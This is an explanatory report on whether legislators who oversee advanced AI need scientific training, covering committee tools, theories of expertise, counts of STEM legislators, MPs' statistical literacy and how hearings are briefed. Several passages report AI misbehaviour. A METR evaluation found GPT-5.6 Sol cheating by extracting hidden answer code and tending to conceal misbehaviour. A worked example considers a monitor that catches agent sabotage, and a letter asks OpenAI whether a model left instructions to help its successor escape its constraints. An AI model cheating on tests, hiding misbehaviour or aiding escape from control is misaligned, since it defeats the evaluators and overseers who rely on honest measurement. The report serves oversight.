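# Scientific qualifications of legislators who oversee advanced AI

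## What does it mean for a legislator to be qualified to oversee AI?

Legislative oversight is a legislature's work of questioning, investigating and correcting those who run or regulate an activity. Writing laws is a separate task, though the same members usually do both. The possible harms from advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, include large cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. Few of the members who question the developers of these systems have scientific training, and people disagree about whether they need any. They disagree partly because "qualified" can mean having a degree, a general grasp of science, fluency in a field's language or the skill to do the field's work.

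### What a committee can do

Most oversight happens in committees, groups of members who each take charge of a subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) is the handbook that the US Congress's own researchers write for members and their staff. They define oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programs, activities and policy implementation, and they add that the same lessons generally apply to private companies. A committee has several tools:

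- It can hold hearings, where witnesses answer members' questions, usually in public.
- It can demand documents, and in Congress it can back the demand with a subpoena, a legally binding order.
- It can set its staff or an audit body to investigate, and publish a report with recommendations.
- It can restrict how an agency spends its budget.
- It can amend a bill to fix what it found, at which point oversight turns into lawmaking.

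Oversight varies greatly in scale, from specialized investigations by select committees to annual hearings on agency spending (Halchin and Kaiser, *Congressional Oversight*, 2012).

An executive regulator applies a law to particular cases by reading a company's filings, carrying out inspections, granting or refusing permission, and imposing fines. It can hire specialists and keep them on one subject for years. A legislative committee, by contrast, has a few hours of hearing time and many other subjects to cover, and it normally decides no individual cases. It asks whether the developer's account is true and whether the regulator is doing what the law requires. Its members therefore need to know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. That takes less knowledge than an inspector needs, but more than a list of prepared questions can provide.

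### An example: one test, three results

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The headline measure was the "50% time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, measured how consistently it finished each one, and calculated the length of task it completes half the time. That length is in human working hours, so the figure does not measure how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

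The difficulty was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same software setup, and the result depended on how it treated those attempts.

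| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

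Now suppose a developer tells a committee that independent testers put its model at 11 hours. The statement is true, and it follows the testers' standard rule. To question it, a member has to grasp several things:

- The hours describe the difficulty of the task for a person, so "11 hours" does not mean that the model stops working after 11 hours.
- Someone chose how to score the cheating, and the other two choices raise the estimate about sixfold and at least twenty-fourfold.
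- A model that stole the answer has not shown that it could do the task honestly. It has not shown that it couldn't, either.
- Even under the usual rule the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.
- The longest tasks take a person about a day, so 270 hours is an extrapolation far outside the test. A critic who quotes only that figure deserves the same questioning.
- The cheating is a finding in its own right. METR also noted that the model had a tendency to conceal misbehavior, which may matter more than the horizon to a committee worried about loss of control.

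For this, somebody must have told the member about the other two numbers, and the member must be able to keep the point in mind when the witness gives a fluent reply. The member doesn't need to write code.

### Four meanings of "qualified"

Two of the four meanings come from sociology. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, were trying to work out who should contribute to technical decisions that affect the public, and they separated the ability to talk with a field's practitioners from the ability to do their work. With a credential and scientific literacy added, the list looks like this:

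- A credential is a degree, licence or job title. A member with a doctorate in chemistry has one, though it covers nothing about how METR tests a language model.
- Scientific literacy is the ability to understand and question a scientific claim, with or without a degree. A literate member who hears "11 hours" asks for the margin of error and the number of tasks.
- Interactional expertise is enough command of a field's language to question its practitioners well without being able to do their work. A member who has it asks how the testers scored the runs that broke the rules, and notices if the witness answers a different question.
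- Contributory expertise is enough skill to do the work of the field. This member could design the test tasks, or read the model's transcripts and decide which attempts were cheating.

Collins and Evans came to hold that anyone with contributory expertise also has interactional expertise, but neither kind requires a credential. They take their main case from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor contaminated their hills. The farmers had contributory expertise but no scientific qualifications. They knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behave on that land, in some respects more than the government scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. People can also have credentials without the relevant expertise. Collins and Evans argue that, outside their own specialism, scientists have nothing special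 to offer to technical decisions in public life.

Collins and Evans allow one partial exception, which they call referred expertise. The manager of a large scientific project may never have done the work of the teams involved, but one who has done research in a related science knows what such work is like and tends to manage better for it. This is probably the best argument for a general science background in a legislator. A former engineer who has watched a test go wrong may be quicker to ask how METR's test could have gone wrong. But Collins and Evans also think that people have exaggerated how widely such experience applies, so we can expect a science degree to help somewhat but shouldn't treat it as sufficient.

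Interactional expertise fits the hearing room most closely, and *Expertise revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2016) gives an example. Harry Collins had spent years among physicists building detectors for gravitational waves. Barry Barish, who led the LIGO detector project, told him that LIGO would reach its target sensitivity because it only had to scale up a 40-metre instrument on which physicists had already reduced the noise. Collins asked whether the smaller instrument had been "power-recycled", a configuration that puts more light into the detector. It hadn't, and LIGO would need to be, so Collins could ask whether the new configuration might introduce new sources of noise. Barish agreed that it might, though he held that dealing with such noise would take hard work but was not a fundamental problem.

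A member needs the same kind of follow-up when a developer quotes 11 hours. In his book, Collins stopped the dialogue just before his own reply and invited readers to guess it. He warned that readers who couldn't guess it understood less than his clear explanation had made them feel they did. A good briefing can presumably also make a committee overestimate how much it understands.

Collins passed for a gravitational-wave physicist in a test with expert judges, but only after nearly a decade of immersion, and the test excluded mathematical questions. He and Evans reject classroom teaching as a substitute and warn against an "interactional expertise lite". Few legislators could give one industry that much time. However, Collins and Evans leave room for less, because they advise a person who falls short of their criteria to ask whether the gaps are serious enough to undermine the work in hand.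 Questioning a witness about a test is a narrower task than passing as a physicist. This evidence comes from physics and from experiments with groups such as colour-blind people, so it is stronger support for the distinction between talking and doing than for any particular number of years a legislator should spend learning about AI.

*Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) recommends that legislators rely on experts but have "some minimal understanding of AI", and that committees mix technical and non-technical members. This minimum standard is modest, close to scientific literacy. Legislators face a harder problem when the experts they rely on contradict each other.

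### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can justifiably trust one of two rival experts while remaining a novice. His novice has no opinions about the subject, or none firm enough to use. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad approaches, assessing the issue oneself or assessing the reliability of the people testifying. The first is extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them a significant advantage. Goldman takes the second and lists five kinds of clue to which expert is reliable.

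The first clue is the experts' arguments. Many statements in an expert's argument are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check whether they are true. A novice can still watch the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, that is some evidence of superior expertise, though Goldman warns that polished speakers can fake it. This clue needs the most subject knowledge, because a listener has to recognise whether a reply is a rebuttal.

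Agreement among other experts looks easier to use, since anyone can count heads. Goldman shows with probability theory why the count can mislead. Take a hypothesis H and an expert X who believes it. The weight of X's opinion is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

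Suppose the first ratio is 4. If Y just repeats X, Y is as likely to agree when H is false as when it is true, so the second ratio is 1 and the total stays at 4. If Y ran a separate test of the same quality, the second ratio is also 4 and the total rises to 16. Ten witnesses who all cite METR's 11.3 hours therefore amount to one measurement. A member without technical training can discover the shared source by asking each witness where the number came from, but has to know that the question matters.

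A legislator needs little subject knowledge to read an expert's credentials or other experts' ratings of that person, but needs some to judge whether they are relevant to the question at hand. For example, a prize in theoretical computer science is little evidence that the winner knows how to score cheating in a coding test.

A legislator needs almost no scientific knowledge to consider experts' interests and biases, which Goldman regards as among the more accessible clues. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material and that it changed no conclusions because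 of it. It also cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A legislator with no scientific knowledge can ask about an arrangement like that. The clue is weaker when everyone has a stake, and Guerrero suggests in *Living with Ignorance* that novices often face this situation. In AI, developers control access to the models, so even an outside tester may depend on their goodwill.

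Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be the best clue to which experts to trust. Most people cannot check today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right has earned trust. Goldman notes that jurors have no opportunity to research a witness's record. A committee does, because it has staff, archives and the power to demand documents. It can compare what a developer said about its last model with what happened. Choosing which past claims were specific enough to check takes some knowledge of the subject. The method also works poorly for harms that have never occurred, since nobody has a record of predicting them.

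Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". He ends by asking what kinds of education and intermediaries could make a novice's trust in experts less blind. A legislature has several possible intermediaries.

### Where the expertise can sit

- Members can hold it themselves, and only they can use it in the middle of an exchange with a witness.
- Staff can find METR's other two figures the night before and write the question. They can also pass a note during the hearing, if the member can use it in time.
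- A technology assessment office, a permanent body inside a legislature that studies technologies for its members, can explain what time horizons measure before any developer quotes one.
- An expert panel, a group of appointed specialists who advise a public body but do not vote on laws, can give a view on which way of scoring the cheating makes sense.
- Witnesses know the most about their own systems and often have the most at stake. A committee that learns everything from them risks capture, the state in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees.

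Expertise in one of these places can partly make up for a lack of it in another. A committee of novices with excellent staff may well do better than a committee with two engineers and no staff, so the number of members with science degrees is a poor measure of a legislature's expertise.

### How to recognise good oversight

The Congressional Research Service leaves the "art" of oversight, including the choice of priorities and strategies, largely to the judgment of members and committees. Finding out whether expertise improves oversight requires something observable, and there are four candidates.

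The questions members ask are the easiest evidence to collect. A researcher can read a transcript and record whether anyone asked how the testers treated cheating, and whether anyone followed up after the first answer. But good questions may have no effect, and members sometimes ask them for publicity. Errors the committee catches are stronger evidence, for example if the developer who said "11 hours" corrects the record, or the committee's report prints all three estimates. A third kind of evidence is the share of the committee's recommendations that are adopted, such as a requirement that developers disclose how testers scored rule-breaking. A high share can mislead, because the committee may have recommended only what the agency already planned to do.

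The public cares about whether oversight prevents harm, but this is the hardest result to observe. If no disaster follows a hearing, the hearing may have helped, or no disaster may have been coming. In fields with frequent accidents, researchers can compare accident rates before and after a change in oversight. They have no such rates for the worst harms that people fear from advanced AI, so studies of AI oversight will have to rely mostly on questions, corrections and recommendations.

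## Who sits on the committees that oversee AI, and what do they know about it?

Few legislators have a STEM background, meaning a degree or job in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether doctors, nurses and other health workers belong in that category, and including them roughly triples the count.

### Legislators with scientific training

The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) gives the past occupations of the 541 people who can serve in the US Congress of 2025–26. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025) covers the 7,523 members of state legislatures, using a database at the Eagleton Institute of Politics. Adding up their categories gives these totals:

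| | Scientists and engineers | With health professions |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2025 | 15 (2.8%) | 48 (8.9%) |
| US state legislatures, March 2025 | 94 (1.2%) | 231 to 287 (3.1% to 3.8%) |

The 15 scientists and engineers in Congress are ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists and a geologist. Congress also has 20 physicians, four dentists, four nurses, two pharmacists, an optometrist, a psychologist and an emergency medical technician. 31% of House members and 47% of senators have practised law. The totals for Congress are rough. The Congressional Research Service notes that its list of professions is not exhaustive and that most members list more than one, so the same person can appear twice.

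They are also a poor guide to who might know something about AI, because they leave out the people most likely to. The 15 include a geologist but not five software company executives, whom the profile counts separately, or a software engineer, a computer systems analyst and a video game developer, whom it lists only under "other occupations".

The New Jersey State Policy Lab reports that the number of state legislators with science, engineering or health backgrounds fell 25%, from 309 in September 2024 to 231 in March 2025. The real fall was probably much smaller. The 2024 categories add up to 311, close to the published total, but the 2025 categories (193 health professionals, 72 scientists and 22 engineers) add up to 287. People counted in two categories could explain the gap, but the lab's breakdown by sex adds up to exactly 231 and includes only 137 health professionals, 56 fewer than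 the category figure. That difference is close to the size of one group, the 57 "other healthcare professionals", such as mental health providers. If the 2025 total leaves that group out and the 2024 total includes it, the comparable decline is about 8%. The number of scientists and engineers fell from 100 to 94.

The legislatures of six states (Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wyoming) had no identifiable scientists or engineers. Both counts cover only American legislators, so they can't be applied to the House of Commons or the European Parliament.

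### How members get their seats

None of the main committees that handle AI in Washington, London or Brussels requires its members to have specific training, experience or independence. The US Constitution sets a minimum age for members of Congress (25 for the House, 30 for the Senate) and a minimum period of citizenship. Parties then decide who sits on each committee.

Each party gets seats on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, as on most House committees, roughly in proportion to its number of House seats. According to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), members and party leaders settle many assignments informally in the weeks between an election and the new Congress, and members who served on a committee in the minority typically stay on it when their party wins control. The Rio Times' *Who Gets the Gavels in the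 New Congress* (2026) explains that House Democrats then choose committee leaders by a caucus vote, and that most new chairs will be the members who already lead for the party on each committee. Parties also fill the seats on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

Seniority can bring some expertise, since a member who has sat through ten years of hearings on a subject has had a chance to learn its vocabulary. But parties don't always choose chairs by seniority. When Democrats took over the House in 2019, they gave all five subcommittee chairs on the Science Committee to members who were new to the committee, as Thomas (2019) reported in *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership*.

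In the House of Commons, the parties agree which of them will chair the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and all MPs can then vote for the chair in a secret ballot. The parties hold their own elections for the other seats. MPs can therefore choose members for their expertise. In 2024 they elected as chair Chi Onwurah, an electrical engineer who had been head of telecoms technology at Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

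In the European Parliament, the political groups appoint committee members, and each committee elects its chair, usually under a deal between the groups. The committees on the internal market and on civil liberties jointly handled the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One of the two members who led that work, Dragoș Tudorache, had been a judge and Romania's interior minister. Expertise can help someone get one of these posts, but it is not a formal criterion.

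### The chairs, and what the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so they take over every committee on 3 January 2027. House Democrats had not ratified their chairs by 30 November, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees* (2026), and several Senate posts were still open.

Zoe Lofgren, the likely next chair of the House Science Committee, is a lawyer who has served in the House for 31 years and has led the committee's Democrats since 2023. She would replace Brian Babin, a dentist. If dentistry counts as a STEM background, the committee would lose a chair who has one, but it seems unlikely to know less about AI as a result. Lofgren's district includes part of Silicon Valley, which gives her easy access to people who build AI systems, but also constituents with a large stake in how Congress treats AI.

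Lofgren named AI, quantum technology and fusion as legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, but most of the oversight she described there concerns cuts to research funding. Under Republican leadership, her committee opened an investigation into the National Academies of Sciences over a report that reaffirmed the evidence for climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *These California lawmakers are positioned to reshape Washington’s climate agenda* (2026). What a committee investigates probably depends far more on the chair's party than on the chair's degree.

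Ted Cruz, the outgoing chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, is a lawyer. Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat in the outgoing Congress, was an executive at the software company RealNetworks before she became a senator. The House Energy and Commerce Committee also matters for AI because it covers telecommunications and much of commerce. Frank Pallone is in line to chair it, as Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*.

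Turnover among ordinary members is unusually high. Almost a quarter of Congress, 110 representatives and 19 senators, will have left their current seats when the new Congress meets, according to an Associated Press analysis in WSOC-TV's *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats*. Some of their replacements have scientific training. *Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms* (Haupt, 2026) mentions a mathematician from Illinois and a microbiologist from Georgia. The mathematician, Daniel Biss, has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the microbiologist, Jasmine Clark, teaches at Emory University. A third new House member, Rebecca Bennett, has a degree in chemical engineering, according to *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (김, 2026), a Korean article that relays New York Times coverage.

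These three additions would bring the number of scientists and engineers to only 18, or 3.3% of Congress, even if all 15 of the present ones came back, and with this much turnover some have probably left. Physicians drew more attention, but their number in the Senate stays at four, because two Republican doctors lost their seats and two Democrats with medical degrees won. According to KJZZ's *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress* (2026), 314 Action, the main recruiter of the Democratic physicians, spent more than $30 million on candidates in state and federal races. Its president credits the wins largely to voters' worries about health care and the cost of living. The new members can therefore contribute more on vaccines than on language models, although a mathematician would presumably follow the statistics of an AI evaluation more easily than most of his colleagues. If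 Democrats repeat what they did in 2019, a newcomer could chair a science subcommittee within weeks.

### What members of Parliament know about probability

A job title is only indirect evidence of what somebody knows. The Royal Statistical Society, the UK's professional body for statisticians, has tested legislators directly. For the *Poll of MPs on statistical skills* (2022), Savanta asked 101 MPs three questions online between November 2021 and January 2022. A different company asked 2,001 members of the public the same questions in December 2021. Another pollster had asked 97 MPs one of the questions, about a coin, in 2011.

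| Correct answers | MPs, 2011 | MPs, 2021–22 | Public, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of two heads from two coin tosses | 40% | 52% | 25% |
| Mean of the die rolls 1, 3, 4, 1 and 6 | not asked | 64% | 25% |
| Mode of the same rolls | not asked | 63% | 23% |
| Chance of having a virus after a positive test | not asked | 16% | 15% |

Two tosses of a fair coin have four equally likely outcomes (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails), so the chance of two heads is 25%. The most common wrong answer was 50%, which 32% of MPs chose in the later survey. The five die rolls add up to 15, so the mean is 3, and the mode is 1 because it comes up most often.

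MPs have probably improved on the coin question, but the evidence is weak. Masters calculates in *Behind the numbers* that the change since 2011 could be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 24. The survey also moved from face-to-face interviews to an online form, where MPs can look up the answer or ask an aide. Experience in Parliament may help. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 68% of those who entered between 2001 and 2009 got the question right, against 38% of those first elected in 2019, though these subgroups are small.

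The virus question matters most for AI. It told MPs that a test has a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, meaning that one in 1,000 people without the virus get a positive result, and that they had tested positive. It then asked for the probability that they had the virus. Many people's instinct is to say 99.9%. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know, because the probability depends on two other numbers, how common the virus is and how often the test detects it. Write p for the share of people who have the virus, s for the share of infected people who test positive, and f for the false-positive rate. Then:

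P(virus, given a positive result) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the test detects 80% of infections and 100,000 people take it.

- If 1% of them have the virus, 800 of the 1,000 infected people test positive, and so do 99 of the 99,000 healthy people. Someone with a positive result has the virus with a probability of 800/899, or 89%.
- If one in 10,000 has it, only 8 infected people test positive, against about 100 healthy people. The probability is now 8/108, or about 7%.

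The false-positive rate is one in 1,000 in both cases.

A legislator can meet the same problem in a hearing on advanced AI. Suppose a developer uses an automated monitor to catch attempted sabotage by its AI agents, and tells a committee that the monitor wrongly flags only one honest session in 1,000. The developer ran a million sessions last month. If 100 of them involved sabotage and the monitor catches 80% of such cases, it raised 80 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so each alarm has about a 7% chance of being real. It also missed 20 cases of sabotage. A member who hears "one in 1,000" and concludes that each alarm is almost certainly real has made the same mistake as one who answers 99.9% about the virus. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the monitor misses almost nothing, because the developer hasn't given its detection rate.

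The AI case is harder than the medical one in one respect. Epidemiologists can estimate how common a virus is by giving a random sample of people a more accurate test. For an AI model that hides what it is doing, a more accurate test may not exist, and without one, the developer doesn't know the other two numbers either. A committee would want to find out whether the developer knows them.

MPs did about twice as well as the public on the coin question and better still on averages, but they had almost no advantage on the virus question. They had six options, including "don't know", so random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. In the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of the public*, vice president Sophie Carr says the public seemed more comfortable than MPs with admitting that they didn't know an answer. This may be more worrying for oversight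 than the scores, because a member who feels sure has little reason to ask a witness for missing numbers.

These surveys measure part of scientific literacy, not knowledge of AI, and they describe the House of Commons before the 2024 general election. MPs also answered without the briefing a committee would normally get, so a low score doesn't show that a committee would misunderstand the issue in a hearing.

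### Do legislators need to use AI to oversee it?

There is less evidence about what legislators know about AI itself. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia and former car dealer, went back to university in his seventies to study machine learning. At a conference in early 2026, he guessed that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members, or about 6%, were following AI policy seriously, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This is only one well-placed member's impression. Beyer attributed the lack of attention to his colleagues' non-technical backgrounds. That can't be the whole explanation if his number is right, because the Congressional Research Service counts at most 13 scientists and engineers in the House, so some of his 25 must have come to the subject from other fields, as he did.

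Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) reported in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, published by the news site Axios in September 2026, that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors had told them they never or rarely use AI. They included Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who answered "Heavens no", and Pallone, who didn't think he had ever used it. Sheldon Whitehouse, the expected chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, said he used little beyond the AI results that Google shows him. These interviews aren't a representative sample either, so they show that some senior legislators don't use AI, but not what share of Congress doesn't. The same article also describes enthusiasts of a similar age, including Bobby Scott, 79, who uses AI every day.

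Some of their colleagues were appalled. One House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said that anyone overseeing AI "has to be someone who's a regular user". John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator who uses AI "for everything", could hardly believe that some senators don't use it. They argue that the technology changes so fast that people who have never tried it can't understand what it can do, and so can't judge its dangers or benefits.

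Pallone replied through a spokesperson, "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator, said he had read a lot about AI and didn't need to use it to write laws about it.

Pallone's comparison works well for the question he was addressing, whether to regulate at all. Legislators learned from doctors and death records that heroin is dangerous, and they can learn about AI-enabled cyberattacks from victims and investigators. The comparison works less well for deciding how to regulate a product that most people use lawfully, because a legislator then has to judge which of its abilities matter and which of a developer's promises are plausible. An afternoon with a chatbot would probably help with that. Kaine's experience shows the risk of relying on whatever AI a legislator happens to encounter. The only AI he knew at all well was a tool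 that summarizes email chains and often gets them wrong, which is a poor basis for estimating what the most capable systems can do.

But using AI teaches a person little about the harms that worry people most. Someone who drafts speeches with a chatbot every day won't find out whether the underlying model can help with a cyberattack, since developers try to make the public version refuse such requests. A legislator also would not have learned from daily use that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 11 hours depended on how METR counted the cheating. And heavy users may come to trust a product because it does their own tasks well.

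Regular use of AI is easy and probably worth encouraging, but it's a weak test of whether someone can oversee AI, and neither camp offered Axios any evidence that users ask better questions than non-users. Several of these legislators lack something more like the "primer" on AI that Rosa DeLauro told Axios she needs. DeLauro, 83, is the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills, and she doesn't use AI personally.

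## How are committee members briefed on science and technology?

A member who wants a primer on AI, as DeLauro does, can ask committee staff, a research office inside the legislature, a scientist on a fellowship, a witness or an AI company. Independent help is scarce. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with the access they had. Noveck testified to a House subcommittee, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980. Briefings from AI companies fill much of the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

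### One hearing from start to finish

On 4 June 2026, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing about AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

The chair, Andy Ogles, set the hearing's subject and included the spread of Chinese AI models, which his committee was already investigating. Another chair might have spent the hearing on whether American developers test their models properly. Ogles also said that his subcommittee had held roundtables and briefings with the leading AI laboratories, so the companies had been informing its members for months before the public hearing.

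Chairs also have the final say over witnesses. Committee staff look for candidates and members of the majority recommend some, but the chair decides, as Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed*, explain. Since 1970, the rules have protected the minority's right to call witnesses of its own on at least one day of a hearing. Four people testified in June:

- a vice president of Google
- the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded
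- the head of a software security start-up
- an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights

Ogles told them that a central oversight question in the coming months would be how CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, carried out a new presidential order on AI. Nobody from CISA was on the panel, so members could learn what companies wanted from the agency but couldn't ask its officials what it was doing.

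Before a hearing, committee staff usually send members a memo with background and a list of witnesses. The House Science Committee calls its version a charter. Hill Heat's *Assessing Policy Options to Increase Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists one for a hearing that February on federal permits for data centers. Going by its title, the hearing was about how to build more data centers, so a member who doubted that the country should have more would have needed another source.

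Each party's staff also draft questions for their own members and rarely publish them. Drafting them is probably the most important step for a member without technical training. If the draft doesn't mention that METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways, the member is unlikely to find out during the hearing. Questions can also come from outside Congress. According to Noveck, the Federation of American Scientists recruited more than 600 volunteer scientists, who contributed information and questions to over 40 congressional hearings. She recommends going further and copying Brazil's Senate, which collected 69,000 questions from the public for 440 hearings in 2024. Staff there pass the most relevant ones to the committee chair, who decides which to use.

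In a hearing, a House member normally gets five minutes, including the witness's answers, so the witness controls much of what the member learns. In January 2026, Zoe Lofgren asked Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, whether federal agencies were still paying for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, after it had generated sexual images of people without their consent. Kratsios said he was not personally involved in that decision and declined to say whether he had recently discussed it with the president (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Members can send written questions afterwards, but the public may not see the exchange. *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Oversight Committee, 2025), the official record of a September 2025 AI hearing, lists one set of such questions with only the note that it "may be available upon request".

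Many congressional hearings produce a transcript but no report. Members who want more information can write letters, but these have no legal force. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. One was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The question was well informed, but the Democrats were in the minority and couldn't make the company's executives testify. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that it was up to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, whether AI chief executives would answer under oath.

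A British select committee usually publishes the questions it wants to investigate, invites written evidence from anyone, hears witnesses and agrees a report drafted by the chair and the committee's staff. The government normally replies within two months, but ministers control the reply and can accept a recommendation without doing much about it. Elections can also interrupt the process. The House of Commons science committee began an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022 and published its final report in May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved. A new government then had to reply to recommendations written for its predecessor.

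### Who testifies

Ban, Park and You compiled the largest record of congressional witnesses, covering 755,540 appearances at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up 25% of the witnesses, businesses and their trade associations 17%, state and local officials 11%, and think tanks and universities 8%. Committees hear about a fifth as many witnesses as they did at the peak in the late 1970s.

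One study measured how analytical the testimony of different groups of witnesses was by counting words associated with reasoning and information in House transcripts. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious organizations scored lowest. The gap was small. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, a federal official used roughly 32 more of these words than a private citizen. The method doesn't measure whether statements are true, so a company witness who gives a misleading account in technical language would score well.

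House committees invite more officials, researchers and companies when they are exploring a subject without a bill in front of them. When they have a bill, they turn to labor unions and membership groups, whose testimony helps members predict the political consequences. If the president belongs to the other party, the share of officials falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rises by about 2 points. Congress will be in that position from January 2027, but the effect is modest. With four witnesses at each hearing, it amounts to about one fewer official in every ten hearings. Ban and colleagues found this effect in hearings on legislation, and it may not hold for oversight hearings, where members often want to question officials from the other party.

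Their data end before Congress began holding regular hearings on advanced AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings called "Oversight of AI", which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and in one place counts ten of sixteen. But 21 people testified, and her list of them gives a lower share:

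| Witnesses at the six hearings | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | 8 |
| Academia and the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia only | 3 |
| Former insiders at technology companies | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Technology companies supplied 38% of the witnesses, or 48% if we include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach puts in both categories. Both are better known as academics who warn about AI than as industry voices. Even the lower figure is well above the 9% of all congressional witnesses who came from corporations between 1960 and 2018. No federal officials testified, although they are the largest group of witnesses in Congress as a whole. However, six hearings of one subcommittee can't show what is typical of AI oversight.

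Leach also argues that senators adopted the industry's claims and dropped the qualifications. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI might "one day" help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without either caveat. Another of her examples is weaker, because Senator Cory Booker said the AI genie was out of the bottle two hearings before an Nvidia executive said the same. Senators also pick up ideas about AI from the press and from each other. Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often senators repeated a claim, so her study shows that this happens but can't show how common it is.

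### The roundtable of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing. The chairs, Eric Burlison and William Timmons, wanted to discuss economic growth, industrial competitiveness and defense (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity*, 2026). Burlison opened by urging leaders to embrace AI's growing capabilities (House Oversight Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026).

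The members had other things on their minds. The news agency AP reported that they asked about, among other things:

- federal workers who may be giving sensitive government data to chatbots
- AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness
- military AI that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds
- the government's use of AI in the war with Iran
- the technology's energy use and its effect on the climate

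Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should fund AI safety research because "We need to know a lot more about how the models work."

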